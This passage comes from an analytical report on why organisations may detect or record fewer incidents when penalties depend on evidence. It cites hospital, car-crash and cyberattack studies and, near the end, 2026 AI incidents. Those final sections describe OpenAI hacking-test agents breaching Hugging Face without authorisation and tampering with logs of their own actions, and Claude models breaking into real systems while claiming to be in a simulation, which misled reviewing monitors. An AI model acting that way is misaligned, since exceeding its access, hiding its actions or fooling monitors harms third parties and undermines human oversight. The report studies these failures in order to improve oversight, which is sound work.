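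Penalties for concealment don't reach Birch either. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, extends the earlier theory to sellers who must pay damages if they are later found to have withheld information. Over a wide range of conditions, higher damages lead sellers to disclose *less*, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller, which makes silence more profitable. The result requires expected damages to be smaller than the amount the buyer overpaid, and it probably wouldn't carry over to government fines, which don't compensate buyers. The definition of the offence does carry over. Dye's sellers owe damages only for hiding information they have, so a seller who never had the information owes nothing.

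### When monitoring creates evidence against the company

So far the company has been a single decision-maker that chooses what to learn, but companies also monitor their employees and may be liable for what they do. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, analysed how this liability affects monitoring. Under the traditional US rule, as restated in Arlen (2012), *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, a company is criminally liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it tried to prevent them and reported them itself. Monitoring deters employees, but it also makes the company more likely to be punished for the crimes that still happen. If the second effect is larger, liability discourages the monitoring it was supposed to encourage.

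The same can happen with an AI system in place of the employees. Suppose close monitoring cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 20% to 10%, but raises the chance that the authorities learn of one from 25% to 80%. The penalty for a known incident is €10 million.

- With little monitoring, the expected penalty is 0.20 × 0.25 × €10 million = €0.5 million.
- With close monitoring, it is 0.10 × 0.80 × €10 million = €0.8 million.

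The monitoring prevents half of the incidents but raises the company's expected penalty by 60%. This happens without any assessor discounting anything. A rule can therefore discourage monitoring even if it scores every known incident perfectly, because monitoring changes which incidents become known.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of safety measure that liability affects differently. Preventive measures make misconduct harder or less rewarding without changing the chance that the authorities detect it, while policing measures make detection and punishment more likely. For an AI system, a block on sending attachments would be preventive, and a log of every attachment sent would be mainly a policing measure. Heavy penalties give a company a clear incentive to install the block but a mixed incentive to keep the log. Birch could therefore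 try hard to prevent incidents and still know very little about those it fails to prevent.

Arlen and Kraakman favour high penalties, with reductions for companies that monitor and report (a later section examines AI versions of this approach). The reductions have to be large enough to make monitoring and reporting worthwhile, and Arlen argues that the 1991 US sentencing guidelines offered too little, especially to large firms whose managers were involved in the crime. She cites research that found that crimes at listed companies lasted as long after the guidelines as before. This is consistent with little change in detection, though many other things affect how long a crime lasts.

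### Avoidance, under-investment and ranking errors

None of these models shows that companies keep fewer logs because of reporting rules. A discount can cause harm even if they do not, and it helps to consider three effects separately.

*Deliberate avoidance* happens when someone at Birch limits records because of the rule. A lawyer might advise the company to delete conversation logs after two weeks so that nobody can count the victims of a fault. Intent is hard to prove because the same policy protects privacy and saves money. To do this deliberately, a manager would have to know the rule, expect it to apply to future incidents and have control over the logs. Many engineers who set retention periods have probably never read a reporting law.

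*Unintended under-investment* can happen without such knowledge. Suppose that Birch's head of engineering asks for €0.3 million for better logs, which would prevent a quarter of incidents, and that Birch values each point of harm avoided at €1 million. The true expected harm is 2 points a year, so the logs are worth €0.5 million. But the discounted scores in Birch's files put expected harm at only 0.8 points a year, so the logs appear to be worth €0.2 million. The finance department rejects the request in good faith. Birch keeps its old logs, so later incidents also get low scores, which weaken the case for the next request.

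A *ranking error* occurs even if no company changes its behaviour. Suppose that assessed points carry no penalty and that Birch lost its logs in a fire. Its incident of true severity 10 still scores 4, while a fully documented incident of severity 5 at Alder scores 5. An inspector with time for only one visit would go to Alder. Researchers using the scores to compare products and customers using them to choose a supplier would make the same mistake.

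The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Removing all penalties would end the financial reason for avoidance but leave the ranking error in place. Punishing companies that destroy evidence might deter the lawyer from giving that advice, but it would not help Birch's finance department value the logs correctly. Better scoring would correct the ranking but would not guarantee that anyone buys better logs, because an incident that nobody notices still gets no score.

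### What else the logs are good for

Full logs would have to bring Birch €1.5 million in benefits to make up for their higher expected cost. The most direct benefit is faster repair. Engineers who can see which requests triggered a fault will usually fix it sooner, and they may notice it before a customer does. If full logs let Birch stop its incident early and so reduced the true severity from 10 to 6, its expected penalty would be €1.2 million. Adding €0.3 million for the logs gives a total of €1.5 million, compared with €0.8 million for thin logs. Early repair would therefore provide more than half of the required saving, and other benefits would have to cover the remaining €0.7 million.

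Security could give a company some reason to keep records. Logs can help it trace a break-in, as they did at WorkOS, and show whether the intruder is still inside. This benefit is largest when the company itself would be the victim, for example if the intruder wants its source code or money.

In court, logs can help either side. A company accused of leaking 10,000 letters can use its logs to prove that it leaked only 412, but the claimants' lawyers can use the same logs to identify 412 people with a claim. Full logs help a company that expects exaggerated accusations but hurt it if it expects accurate ones, so a company with a bad system has less reason to want them.

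An insurer could charge less for a company that can limit and measure its losses, and a business customer could require audit logs in its contract. Both would have to check what Birch records, because a discount for ticking a box marked "logging" would reward the promise to keep logs whether or not Birch kept them. Consumers are in a weaker position because most have no practical way to compare the logs kept for two chatbots.

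These benefits depend on which logs a company keeps. Birch could store error messages and software versions, which help it repair faults, and sign-in records, which help it catch intruders, but not records of who received whose documents. That would capture most of the private benefits and leave out the one record that measures harm to other people. The required saving should therefore be compared with the value of the additional logs, which may be far lower than the value of logging in general.

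### When the incentive is real, weak or absent

A company has a real incentive to record less when it controls the evidence that determines its score or its duty to report, outsiders are unlikely to discover the facts, a high score is expensive, and the extra logs would be of little use to the company itself. Small harms to many strangers fit these conditions well, because each victim knows little about what happened, and Birch doesn't lose much by not knowing more.

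The incentive to record less is weak when missing evidence lowers the severity score only slightly, as in CVSS, or when a low score changes nothing the company cares about. It is also weak when the harm is visible. If an AI system causes a fatal crash on a public road, police and journalists will investigate no matter what the operator recorded, so thin logs may create only a few days of doubt. A company that would itself lose heavily from an incident also has less reason to record less, because preventing the next one may be worth more than anything it could save on penalties.

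In the model, a company cannot improve its expected outcome by keeping thin logs if the evidence factor is 1.0 for everyone and missing logs neither lower the base score nor hide the incident. If missing logs do either, an authority needs another source of evidence or a rule that leaves companies worse off when evidence is missing, such as the worst-case default that a later section tests with the same numbers. Even then, full logs still cost money, and a company that gets less than €0.3 million of use from them will not pay for them voluntarily.

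## Evidence from hospitals, cars and cyberattacks

The models in the last section show how a company could gain by recording less, but not whether real organisations behave that way. Hospitals, carmakers and victims of cyberattacks have been counting their own failures for longer than AI companies have, and researchers have studied what they leave out.

These studies concern three stages of the funnel described in the first section: detecting an incident, recording it and reporting it to outsiders. An incident can drop out at any stage without anyone acting in bad faith. A hospital that rarely scans its patients will miss blood clots and look safer than one that scans often, even if nobody there has thought about how regulators use the count. Researchers call this distortion surveillance bias. It makes comparisons unreliable, but it does not show that a rule discourages record-keeping. Showing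 that requires evidence that organisations change what they do because of the rule.

### Hospitals that scan more find more clots

After an operation, a blood clot can form in a leg vein and travel to the lungs, where it may be fatal. Hospitals give patients blood thinners to prevent clots and use scans to find them. US authorities have used the rate of clots after surgery as a measure of hospital quality.

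*Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) tested whether that rate reflects the quality of care or the amount of scanning. It used 2009 and 2010 claims to Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The claims covered 954,926 discharges of surgical patients from 2,786 hospitals (HealthDay, *Surveillance Bias Noted in VTE Measurement*). The hospitals that scanned least diagnosed 5.0 clots per 1,000 discharges, and those that scanned most diagnosed 13.5 (MDedge, *VTE rate does not accurately measure quality care*).

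If clots were equally common at both groups of hospitals, and the hospitals that scanned the most found them all, those that scanned the least found only 37% (5.0 ÷ 13.5). A patient who relied on the published rate would then choose a hospital that missed most of its clots. The higher rate may overstate the harm, though, because some clots found by scanning would have cleared without causing symptoms.

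Cause and effect could also run the other way, since doctors order scans when they suspect a clot, so a hospital whose patients have more clots will scan more. This explains less easily why hospitals with higher quality scores, which gave preventive treatment more often, had worse clot rates even after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk. Edwin Livingston, an editor at *JAMA*, which published the study, cautioned that many of the treated patients were probably unlikely to benefit, so more prevention does not prove better care. Surveillance bias still seems the best explanation for much of the gap. Measuring how much would require scanning a random sample of patients at every hospital.

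Medicare later tied payments to measures of this sort. Since the 2015 fiscal year, its Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program has cut payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores for infections and other complications, including clots after surgery. A 2015 study in *JAMA* examined the first round, in which 721 of 3,284 hospitals were penalised. The researchers scored each hospital from 0 to 8 on characteristics associated with good care. Hospitals with higher scores also did better on nine of ten publicly reported measures. Yet the programme penalised 67% of the hospitals with the top score (37 of 55) and only 13% of those with a score of zero (53 of 422).

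Either better detection or sicker patients could produce that pattern. The programme penalised 62% of the most teaching-intensive hospitals, which take many of the hardest cases, and 17% of non-teaching hospitals. The researchers did not measure how thoroughly each hospital checked for complications, so their findings are weaker evidence of surveillance bias than the study of clots.

The penalty gives hospitals a reason to look for harm less often. *CMS penalty program not linked to hospital safety improvements* (Mathias, 2019) summarises a later study of 15.4 million Medicare patients at 3,238 hospitals between July 2014 and November 2016. Penalised hospitals recorded 2.72 of the targeted harms per 1,000 episodes of care, compared with 2.06 at other hospitals. These rates did not change significantly after the penalties, though recorded harm should have fallen if hospitals had responded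 by scanning less.

That is some evidence against the idea that penalties quickly lead to poorer detection, but it is not conclusive. A rise in real harm could have hidden a fall in detection, and two years is a short time for medical habits to change. Hospitals may also be unusually resistant to this incentive, because the doctor who orders a scan is worried about a particular patient and does not personally pay the penalty. A manager deciding how long an AI company keeps its logs has no similar concern for a particular person.

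### Cars that report their own crashes

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain named carmakers and operators to report some crashes. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which controls steering and speed while the driver stays attentive. A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The company need not show that the system caused the crash, so the order avoids the disputes over causation that arise under most reporting triggers in the state AI laws.

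However, the duty begins only when the company receives notice of the crash. Suppose two carmakers, Alder and Birch, each sell 100,000 cars with the same Level 2 system, and each company's cars have 50 reportable crashes in a year. When an airbag fires in one of Alder's cars, the car automatically notifies Alder and transmits whether the system was on. Alder learns of 48 crashes this way and reports them all. Birch's cars transmit nothing, so Birch hears about a crash only if an owner, a lawyer, an investigator or a journalist gets in touch. It learns of 15 crashes, but in five of them nobody mentions that the system was on. Birch therefore reports ten crashes and looks almost five times as safe as Alder.

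These numbers are invented, but NHTSA warns about this effect. A maker with advanced data transmission "may report a higher number of crashes than a manufacturer with limited access", simply because the other maker depends on conventional reports. The agency also warns against assuming that the data are statistically representative of all crashes. The problem is worst for Level 2 cars, which usually belong to private owners and often record little. Automated driving systems tend to record much more, so comparing a robotaxi operator with a maker of Level 2 cars is especially unreliable.

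Even perfect detection would not make the published totals comparable, because companies do not have to tell the agency how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. A company with twice as many reports as another may just have twice as many cars.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) defines notice broadly, to include information from any source and in any form, even a customer's unverified allegation. A company that has heard about a crash therefore cannot delay its report by saying that the evidence is weak. But it does not have to look for missing details after its first report, and the definition does not require it to collect data from its cars.

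Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks afterwards. It learned of another, in Philadelphia, when federal investigators called a month after the crash. Ford had programmes that collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but they did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag firing. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* quotes the investigators' finding that these programmes were "never intended to serve L2 SGO requirements", meaning the Level 2 rules in the Standing General Order.

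The investigators came from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal body. The safety issues it found included manufacturers' inadequate awareness of crashes and the lack of federal requirements for recording data (NTSB, 2026). It recommended that the road-safety agency require new Level 2 cars to notify their makers of reportable crashes. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, went further and argued that any company technically able to receive such data should have a duty to identify and report crashes.

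Neither account shows that Ford limited its data to avoid reports. Cost or privacy could explain the design, and the engineers may not have considered the order. Five years after the order began, some other makers still receive detailed crash data almost immediately, even though this raises their counts. They presumably find the data useful enough to accept looking worse. Reporting under the order is therefore good evidence of surveillance bias, but little evidence that a reporting duty has made anyone collect less.

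### What changed in the crash-reporting order in 2025

The agency amended the order in April 2025, effective 16 June. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes and must report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly. The less serious crashes are generally reportable only if the expected damage exceeds $1,000, but those below that threshold must still be reported if the vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved. The agency also removed most duplicate reports and no longer requires a monthly report when a company has nothing to report.

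A crash involving a Level 2 car no longer has to be reported just because the car was towed. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticises this change. A Level 2 crash must now be reported only if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car struck a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. A fall in Level 2 reports after June 2025 could therefore reflect the narrower rule, safer cars or poorer detection, and the totals alone don't show which.

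In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged, including the definition of notice. It had by then reviewed thousands of reports. It estimates that reporting will take companies a total of 19,208 hours a year, and it declined to add near misses because of the extra work. It is planning a regulation to make the order's requirements permanent and may reconsider the definition then. The published crash files for the amended order ran to 15 May 2026.

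### Harm that hospital staff see but do not record

The clot and crash figures do not show how much harm the less watchful organisations missed. Inspectors for the US health department's inspector general got closer to an answer by compiling their own list of harms. They reviewed Medicare patients' medical records, identified harm caused by care, and checked whether the hospitals' own safety systems had recorded the same events.

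HHS OIG's 2012 *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that the hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured 14% of the harms among patients discharged in October 2008. Staff had not thought that another 61% were reportable. The remaining 25% were kinds of harm that staff commonly reported but had not reported in these cases. Health Data Management's *Survey* puts the number of hospitals at 189. All of them had a reporting system, which administrators relied on heavily to find problems. Hospital accreditors generally did not examine how those systems collected events unless a problem had already come to light.

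The inspectors repeated the exercise with 770 patients discharged in October 2018, who had suffered 299 harms. In 2023, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of these harms. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the results:

| What happened to the harm | Share of the 266 harms |
|---|---|
| The hospital's safety systems captured it | 35% |
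| The systems did not capture it | 49% |
| The inspectors could not tell | 16% |

Part of the fall in missed harms from 86% to 49%, which TechTarget treats as an improvement, comes from a change in what the inspectors counted. In 2012 they looked only at incident reporting systems, which depend heavily on staff filing reports, but in the later study they accepted any surveillance system. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured harms, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%. Many of these harms might have counted as missed in 2012.

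Hospital staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and for roughly another sixth, recording the event was not standard practice. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of these decisions to narrow definitions of harm. For example, a nurse may treat a drug reaction and write it in the patient's chart but see it as a known side effect rather than a safety incident, so the hospital's safety team never counts it.

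Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harms than temporary ones, which is worrying for any scheme that assumes the worst incidents will come to light by themselves. Hospitals also investigated only 17 of the 48 captured harms for which the inspectors had enough information, and 11 of these led to improvements.

Teaching hospitals missed harms more often than other hospitals, perhaps because they provide more complex care. This complicates the usual explanation of the Medicare penalties, that leading hospitals appear worse because they check for harm more thoroughly. The findings are compatible, since a teaching hospital could scan its patients often and still have a poor incident reporting system. But they show that a hospital's reputation is a poor guide to how much harm it detects.

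Neither inspection tested whether fear of penalties had led hospitals to adopt narrow definitions. Busy staff and honest disagreement about which complications count as harm could explain most of the gap. The inspectors could measure the gap only because hospitals must keep medical records to treat their patients, whether or not they report safety incidents. If Birch's AI assistant sends someone's letter to a stranger and no log is kept, there may be no other record, like a patient's chart, to show that it happened.

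### Why lawyers ask for no written report

After a cyberattack, companies often hire a forensic firm to find out how the attackers got in. Customers who sue in the US can demand documents relevant to their claims, including the forensic firm's report. The company can refuse if the report is privileged, which broadly means that it was made to give legal advice or to prepare for litigation. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over such a report, and other courts have since made similar rulings.

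Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators about the effects of legal privilege. None of the 23 lawyers they questioned always encouraged a final written report, and about half said their standard practice was to tell the forensic firm not to write one. One lawyer had obtained written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most 25% after it. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

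Bad findings were the least likely to be written down. Several lawyers said they would probably not ask for a report if the company's security had been extremely poor, if it had responded negligently or if a lawsuit was likely. They were more willing to ask for one when an attack had succeeded despite strong security. The written reports therefore make hacked companies' security look better than it was. An insurer or regulator who studied only those reports would overestimate how often good security fails and see too few examples of bad security.

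The lack of a written report can also make the next incident more likely. Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that technical staff struggle to get money for improvements without a written recommendation from an outside expert. Similarly, in the last section, Birch's finance department rejected better logs because its own files made incidents look cheap. Many of the lawyers replied that a spoken briefing is enough. Investigators and some other lawyers disagreed, partly because staff leave and complicated advice gets garbled when passed on by word of mouth.

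Published legal advice matches what the interviewees described. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* quotes a law firm's suggestion that companies consider having no investigative reports. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Valdetero and Taetzsch, 2025) advises companies to give substantive breach updates by phone where possible, because recipients can easily forward an email. The practice therefore seems to have continued after the interviews.

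These interviews are the most direct evidence that legal risk changes what organisations write down. Lawyers described their own conduct and gave liability as their reason, and several dated the change to a particular ruling. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or prove what caused it. They found many of the lawyers through insurers' lists of approved firms, and lawyers who depended on insurers for work were the most likely to oppose written reports. In-house lawyers, whom they did not interview, might have answered differently.

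The effect has limits. Most interviewees thought that fear of lawsuits rarely stops a company from testing its security before an attack, because the benefits are much larger than the legal risk, though some lawyers did tone down the results or keep a damaging assessment in draft. A company that asks for no forensic report may still have all the raw data in its logs, and a regulator with technical staff could analyse it if it asks before the company's normal deletion schedule removes the data. The lawyers were responding to lawsuits, so it is still a guess that lowering severity ratings when evidence is missing would have the same effect.

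### Known incidents that go unreported

An organisation can detect and record an incident without reporting it, even when the law requires a report. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* covers 94 harms that hospitals had captured. The hospitals were required to report 15 of these to Medicare's administrators or a state, but reported five. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79.

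Fifteen is a small sample, and it excludes harms that hospitals never recorded. If the roughly 130 unrecorded harms were reportable at the same rate as the recorded ones, about 21 more reports were due, and hospitals would have filed only five of about 36. More reports would then be missing because hospitals never recorded the harm than because they failed to pass on a harm they had recorded, so punishing only concealment would not address most of the missing reports.

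For cyberattacks, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, looked for signs that companies hide the worst cases from investors. Companies with shares on US stock markets had to disclose attacks that materially damaged their business, but managers had a good deal of freedom to decide what was material. The researchers collected 276 attacks on 156 companies between 2010 and 2015 and sorted them into three groups:

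| Group | Attacks | Change in share price over about a month |
|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed the attack before outsiders found it, or at the same time | 143 | −0.72% |
| The company knew for at least two days and outsiders revealed the attack | 47 | −3.56% |
| The company treated the attack as immaterial | 86 | Not part of the main comparison |

The price changes are measured relative to the whole market, starting when investors learned of the attack. If a bigger fall means a more damaging attack, companies disclosed the mild attacks and withheld the severe ones. The disclosure models in the last section predict this when investors cannot tell whether a silent company has anything to hide.

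Amir and colleagues used the same figures to estimate how suspicious investors must be before a company speaks up. A manager gains nothing by staying silent once investors have already marked down the shares by as much as disclosure would. That markdown equals the chance that the company is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average damage from hidden attacks. If the damage from disclosed attacks is spread evenly between zero and the worst loss that a company would disclose, that worst loss is twice the average:

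(2 × 0.72%) ÷ 3.56% ≈ 40%

On this estimate, managers disclose an attack only when investors already see about a 40% chance of one. This does not mean that companies hide 40% of attacks. The estimate falls to 20% if the worst disclosed loss is no greater than the average, and rises to 69% if the calculation uses companies' own damage estimates instead of share prices.

The main difficulty is that the researchers could study a hidden attack only after someone exposed it. Outsiders are more likely to expose a large attack, for example because thousands of stolen card numbers turn up in fraud cases. Even if companies hid mild and severe attacks equally often, the exposed ones would therefore be worse than average. The researchers tried to correct for this using differences between industries, but that does not account for differences in size between attacks in the same industry.

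Share prices may also have fallen because investors disliked the concealment itself. Measures that avoid this problem also suggest that withheld attacks were more severe, but they provide weaker evidence. On a ten-point severity index, withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and disclosed attacks 4.32. Companies' own estimates of the damage, as a share of their market value, were about three times as high for withheld attacks as for disclosed ones, but these estimates were available for only 32 attacks.

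Evidence about motives is more useful here because it bears on whether managers *chose* to stay silent. Companies whose top executives held more of their wealth in company shares and options withheld 33% of attacks, compared with 23% at other companies. Chance could easily produce that gap in a sample of 133. But at the companies with larger executive stakes, the withheld attacks were more severe than the disclosed ones, while at the other companies severity barely differed. This fits the idea that executives stay silent when disclosure would cost them money.

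Reporting rules may also affect how many attacks companies withhold. Companies incorporated in states that require notice of certain breaches to the state's attorney general withheld 11.8% of attacks, compared with 19.0% for companies incorporated elsewhere. But breach laws usually protect a state's residents wherever the company is incorporated, so this comparison is a poor test of whether the laws work. The data also end in 2015, long before the SEC's four-day disclosure rule.

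Most attacks never became public under a company's name. Amir and colleagues compared the cases in their data with anonymous counts that security firms contributed to Verizon's annual breach reports. In the information industry, 38% of breaches were publicly known, about eight times the average, which implies an overall rate of only around 5%. That figure exaggerates concealment because the anonymous counts include private companies, which have no stock-market investors to inform. It also omits attacks that victims never noticed.

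### Which organisations changed their behaviour

The studies differ in where the information disappeared and in whether anyone meant it to.

| Evidence | Where information disappeared | Bias or changed behaviour? | Main rival explanation or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilimoria and colleagues, clots | Detection | Surveillance bias only | Hospitals with more clots may scan more |
| The 2015 *JAMA* study, Medicare penalties | Probably detection | Surveillance bias at most | Penalised hospitals may treat sicker patients |
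| NHTSA, car crashes | Detection | Surveillance bias only | Reports also rise with the number of cars and miles |
| HHS OIG, patient harm | Recording, then reporting | Neither tested | Staff may honestly disagree about what counts as harm |
| Schwarcz and colleagues, forensic reports | Recording | Changed behaviour, by lawyers' own account | Interviews cannot show how common it is |
| Amir and colleagues, withheld attacks | Reporting | Deliberate silence, probably | Outsiders may expose mainly the severe attacks |

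All the evidence of deliberate behaviour comes from organisations that already knew something bad had happened, partly because what organisations do after that point is easier to study. A lawyer remembers telling a forensic firm not to write a report, and an exposed attack has a date on which the company first knew of it. If Birch decides not to install detailed logging, there is no incident to investigate and perhaps no record of the decision. These studies would have been unlikely to find companies that avoid detecting incidents even if there were many, so the absence of such cases is only weak evidence that companies don't do this.

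Avoidance is also likely to be less common at the detection stage, because limiting logging in advance means giving up a useful tool to avoid a problem that may never arise. Someone who suppresses a report after an attack already knows what it would reveal and who might sue. Hospitals kept recording complications after Medicare began to penalise them, and some carmakers kept collecting data that raised their crash totals. An AI company that wanted to reduce its legal risk would therefore probably first limit what its staff write after an incident, and only later, if at all, limit what its systems record beforehand.

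A better test would compare how long companies keep logs before and after a reporting law takes effect, using similar companies not covered by the law as a control. New York's law on frontier AI developers, which starts in January 2027, offers a chance to do this, but few developers are large enough to be covered, and most of those are already regulated by California. Researchers would also need to know the companies' retention periods now, before the law can influence them.

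## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about visibility

Evidence from hospitals, carmakers and hacked companies applies only indirectly to AI companies. But in the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of incidents that their models had caused and the companies had missed for days or months. Both had kept enough records to reconstruct much of what happened, though they were much worse at noticing the incidents and recognising their severity.

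### How OpenAI judged the warning signs

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents, working through many steps without a person directing them, and were not supposed to have internet access. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's August technical report shows that staff had noticed something unusual three times before the breach.

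| Date | What staff could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an internal file service as a message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
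| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out the file service. Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | The security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
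| 20 July | Files that the agents had stored contained Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |

OpenAI does not give the reason for the decision on 27 June. Scanning a network is roughly what one would expect from agents in a hacking test, and nobody yet knew of any harm outside the company. A responder who rated only proven harm would have rated the alert low. But the responders also had reason to expect something worse, because agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate.

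The July outage led to a stronger response, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Responders had identified a message board eight days earlier. More logging would not have solved this problem, because the company already had the information. Someone needed to connect the two events, as the assessors did with the Grok images.

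In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) describe the early signs as missed chances. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It is harder to judge whether the June decision was unreasonable at the time. That depends partly on how many similar alerts the responders were handling and how many turned out to be harmless, and OpenAI gives neither figure.

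The discovery involved some luck. The 19 July alert concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI states played no part in the breach of Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI took about a week to learn what its agents had done. Without that activity, it might have taken longer. The two companies then confirmed the link by comparing evidence, which, as at WorkOS, required records from both sides. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and Hugging Face's own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

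OpenAI reconstructed events far better than it detected them. Its investigators found that agents wrote their first file to the service at 07:59 UTC on 20 April, exactly three months before the company linked its agents to Hugging Face. A company that kept only a daily tally like Birch's might have received the same alert on 19 July and had no records to trace it.

### What the monitors were watching

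OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It had used this software mainly on its staff's internal coding work, not on research tests such as ExploitGym. A company can therefore have good monitoring on average and still see very little where a particular incident happens.

OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to training and testing. It says its present system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the test is easy because OpenAI expanded the system in response to this incident and knew what it had to catch. OpenAI does not report how many false alarms the system would have raised in the same week. A page also helps only if someone acts on it, and responders who received an alert two weeks before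 the breach let the run continue. The next section examines the rule OpenAI has since adopted about when staff should pause a run.

Anthropic tested its new monitors on incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but some that review the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led these monitors to treat the harm as unreal. A company could therefore keep complete logs and still give such an incident a low severity rating.

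### OpenAI's "no evidence" statements

OpenAI's report includes several statements that investigators found no evidence of something worse. The value of each statement depends on the records behind it, as the calculation for Alder and Birch in the first section showed.

| What OpenAI states | What a reader would need to know |
|---|---|
| It has no evidence that agents' use of other people's Hugging Face accounts on 26 May was connected to the July breach | Whether the May records show everything those agents found and passed on, and whether Hugging Face checked the same accounts |
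| It found no evidence that any other internal task had fetched or run a tampered software image that agents had planted | Whether the logs list every download in the period, and whether agents with administrator access could have changed them |
| It has not identified evidence of wider effects on "Organization 1", an unnamed company where agents used a customer's account | Whether Organization 1 searched its own logs |
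| It found "little evidence" that agents tried to thwart human reviewers, and none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see | Whether OpenAI had a copy of the logs that the agents could not reach |

The statement about Organization 1 would be stronger if it came from Organization 1 itself, which has the best view of its own systems. OpenAI has such a statement from Modal, a cloud company where agents took over a customer's application, confirming that the agents had not compromised Modal's platform.

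METR and Redwood Research, which examined part of the incident for OpenAI, told Forlini that the agents' work included a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. OpenAI can vouch only for the attempts it observed, and a completely successful attempt would be the hardest to observe. But the agents wrote very openly about these attempts in their reasoning, so if that reasoning was stored intact, investigators had a good chance of finding any others.

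The report dates many of the agents' actions to the minute, but it does not state how long OpenAI keeps each kind of log or what share of the agents' activity the logs cover. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the Alder and Birch calculation with OpenAI's figures.

### Anthropic's widening searches

Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing stored transcripts, which are logs of what a model read, wrote and did. It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, as Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, points out in a letter to the company.

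| Search | What Anthropic searched | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| July | About 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access | Three incidents, the earliest from April |
| August | A set of transcripts that the July search had missed | A fourth incident, from January |
| Published 9 September | About 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking | The same four, and no others as severe |
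| Published 9 October | Runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that allow it | Less severe actions of four kinds |

In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to pick out the relevant transcripts. The agent overlooked some of them, so the July count left out one incident in four. The company noticed the gap only while collecting transcripts for METR, which is investigating the incidents.

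The September search first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful but weak check, because Anthropic designed the search knowing what those incidents looked like, and a method that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four one time in sixteen.

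These findings depended on how long Anthropic had kept its transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, a search that began on 23 July would have reached back only to 23 June and missed the April incident. The transcripts of the January incident would also have been deleted months before anyone looked for them.

Anthropic also used the stored transcripts to revise its judgement of severity. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet and Claude appeared to believe that its targets were part of the exercise. It then reran the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence. In September it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified their actions, and had been reckless. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on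 what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The early rating was milder and rested on less analysis. An evidence discount would make such ratings permanent if nobody went back to check them.

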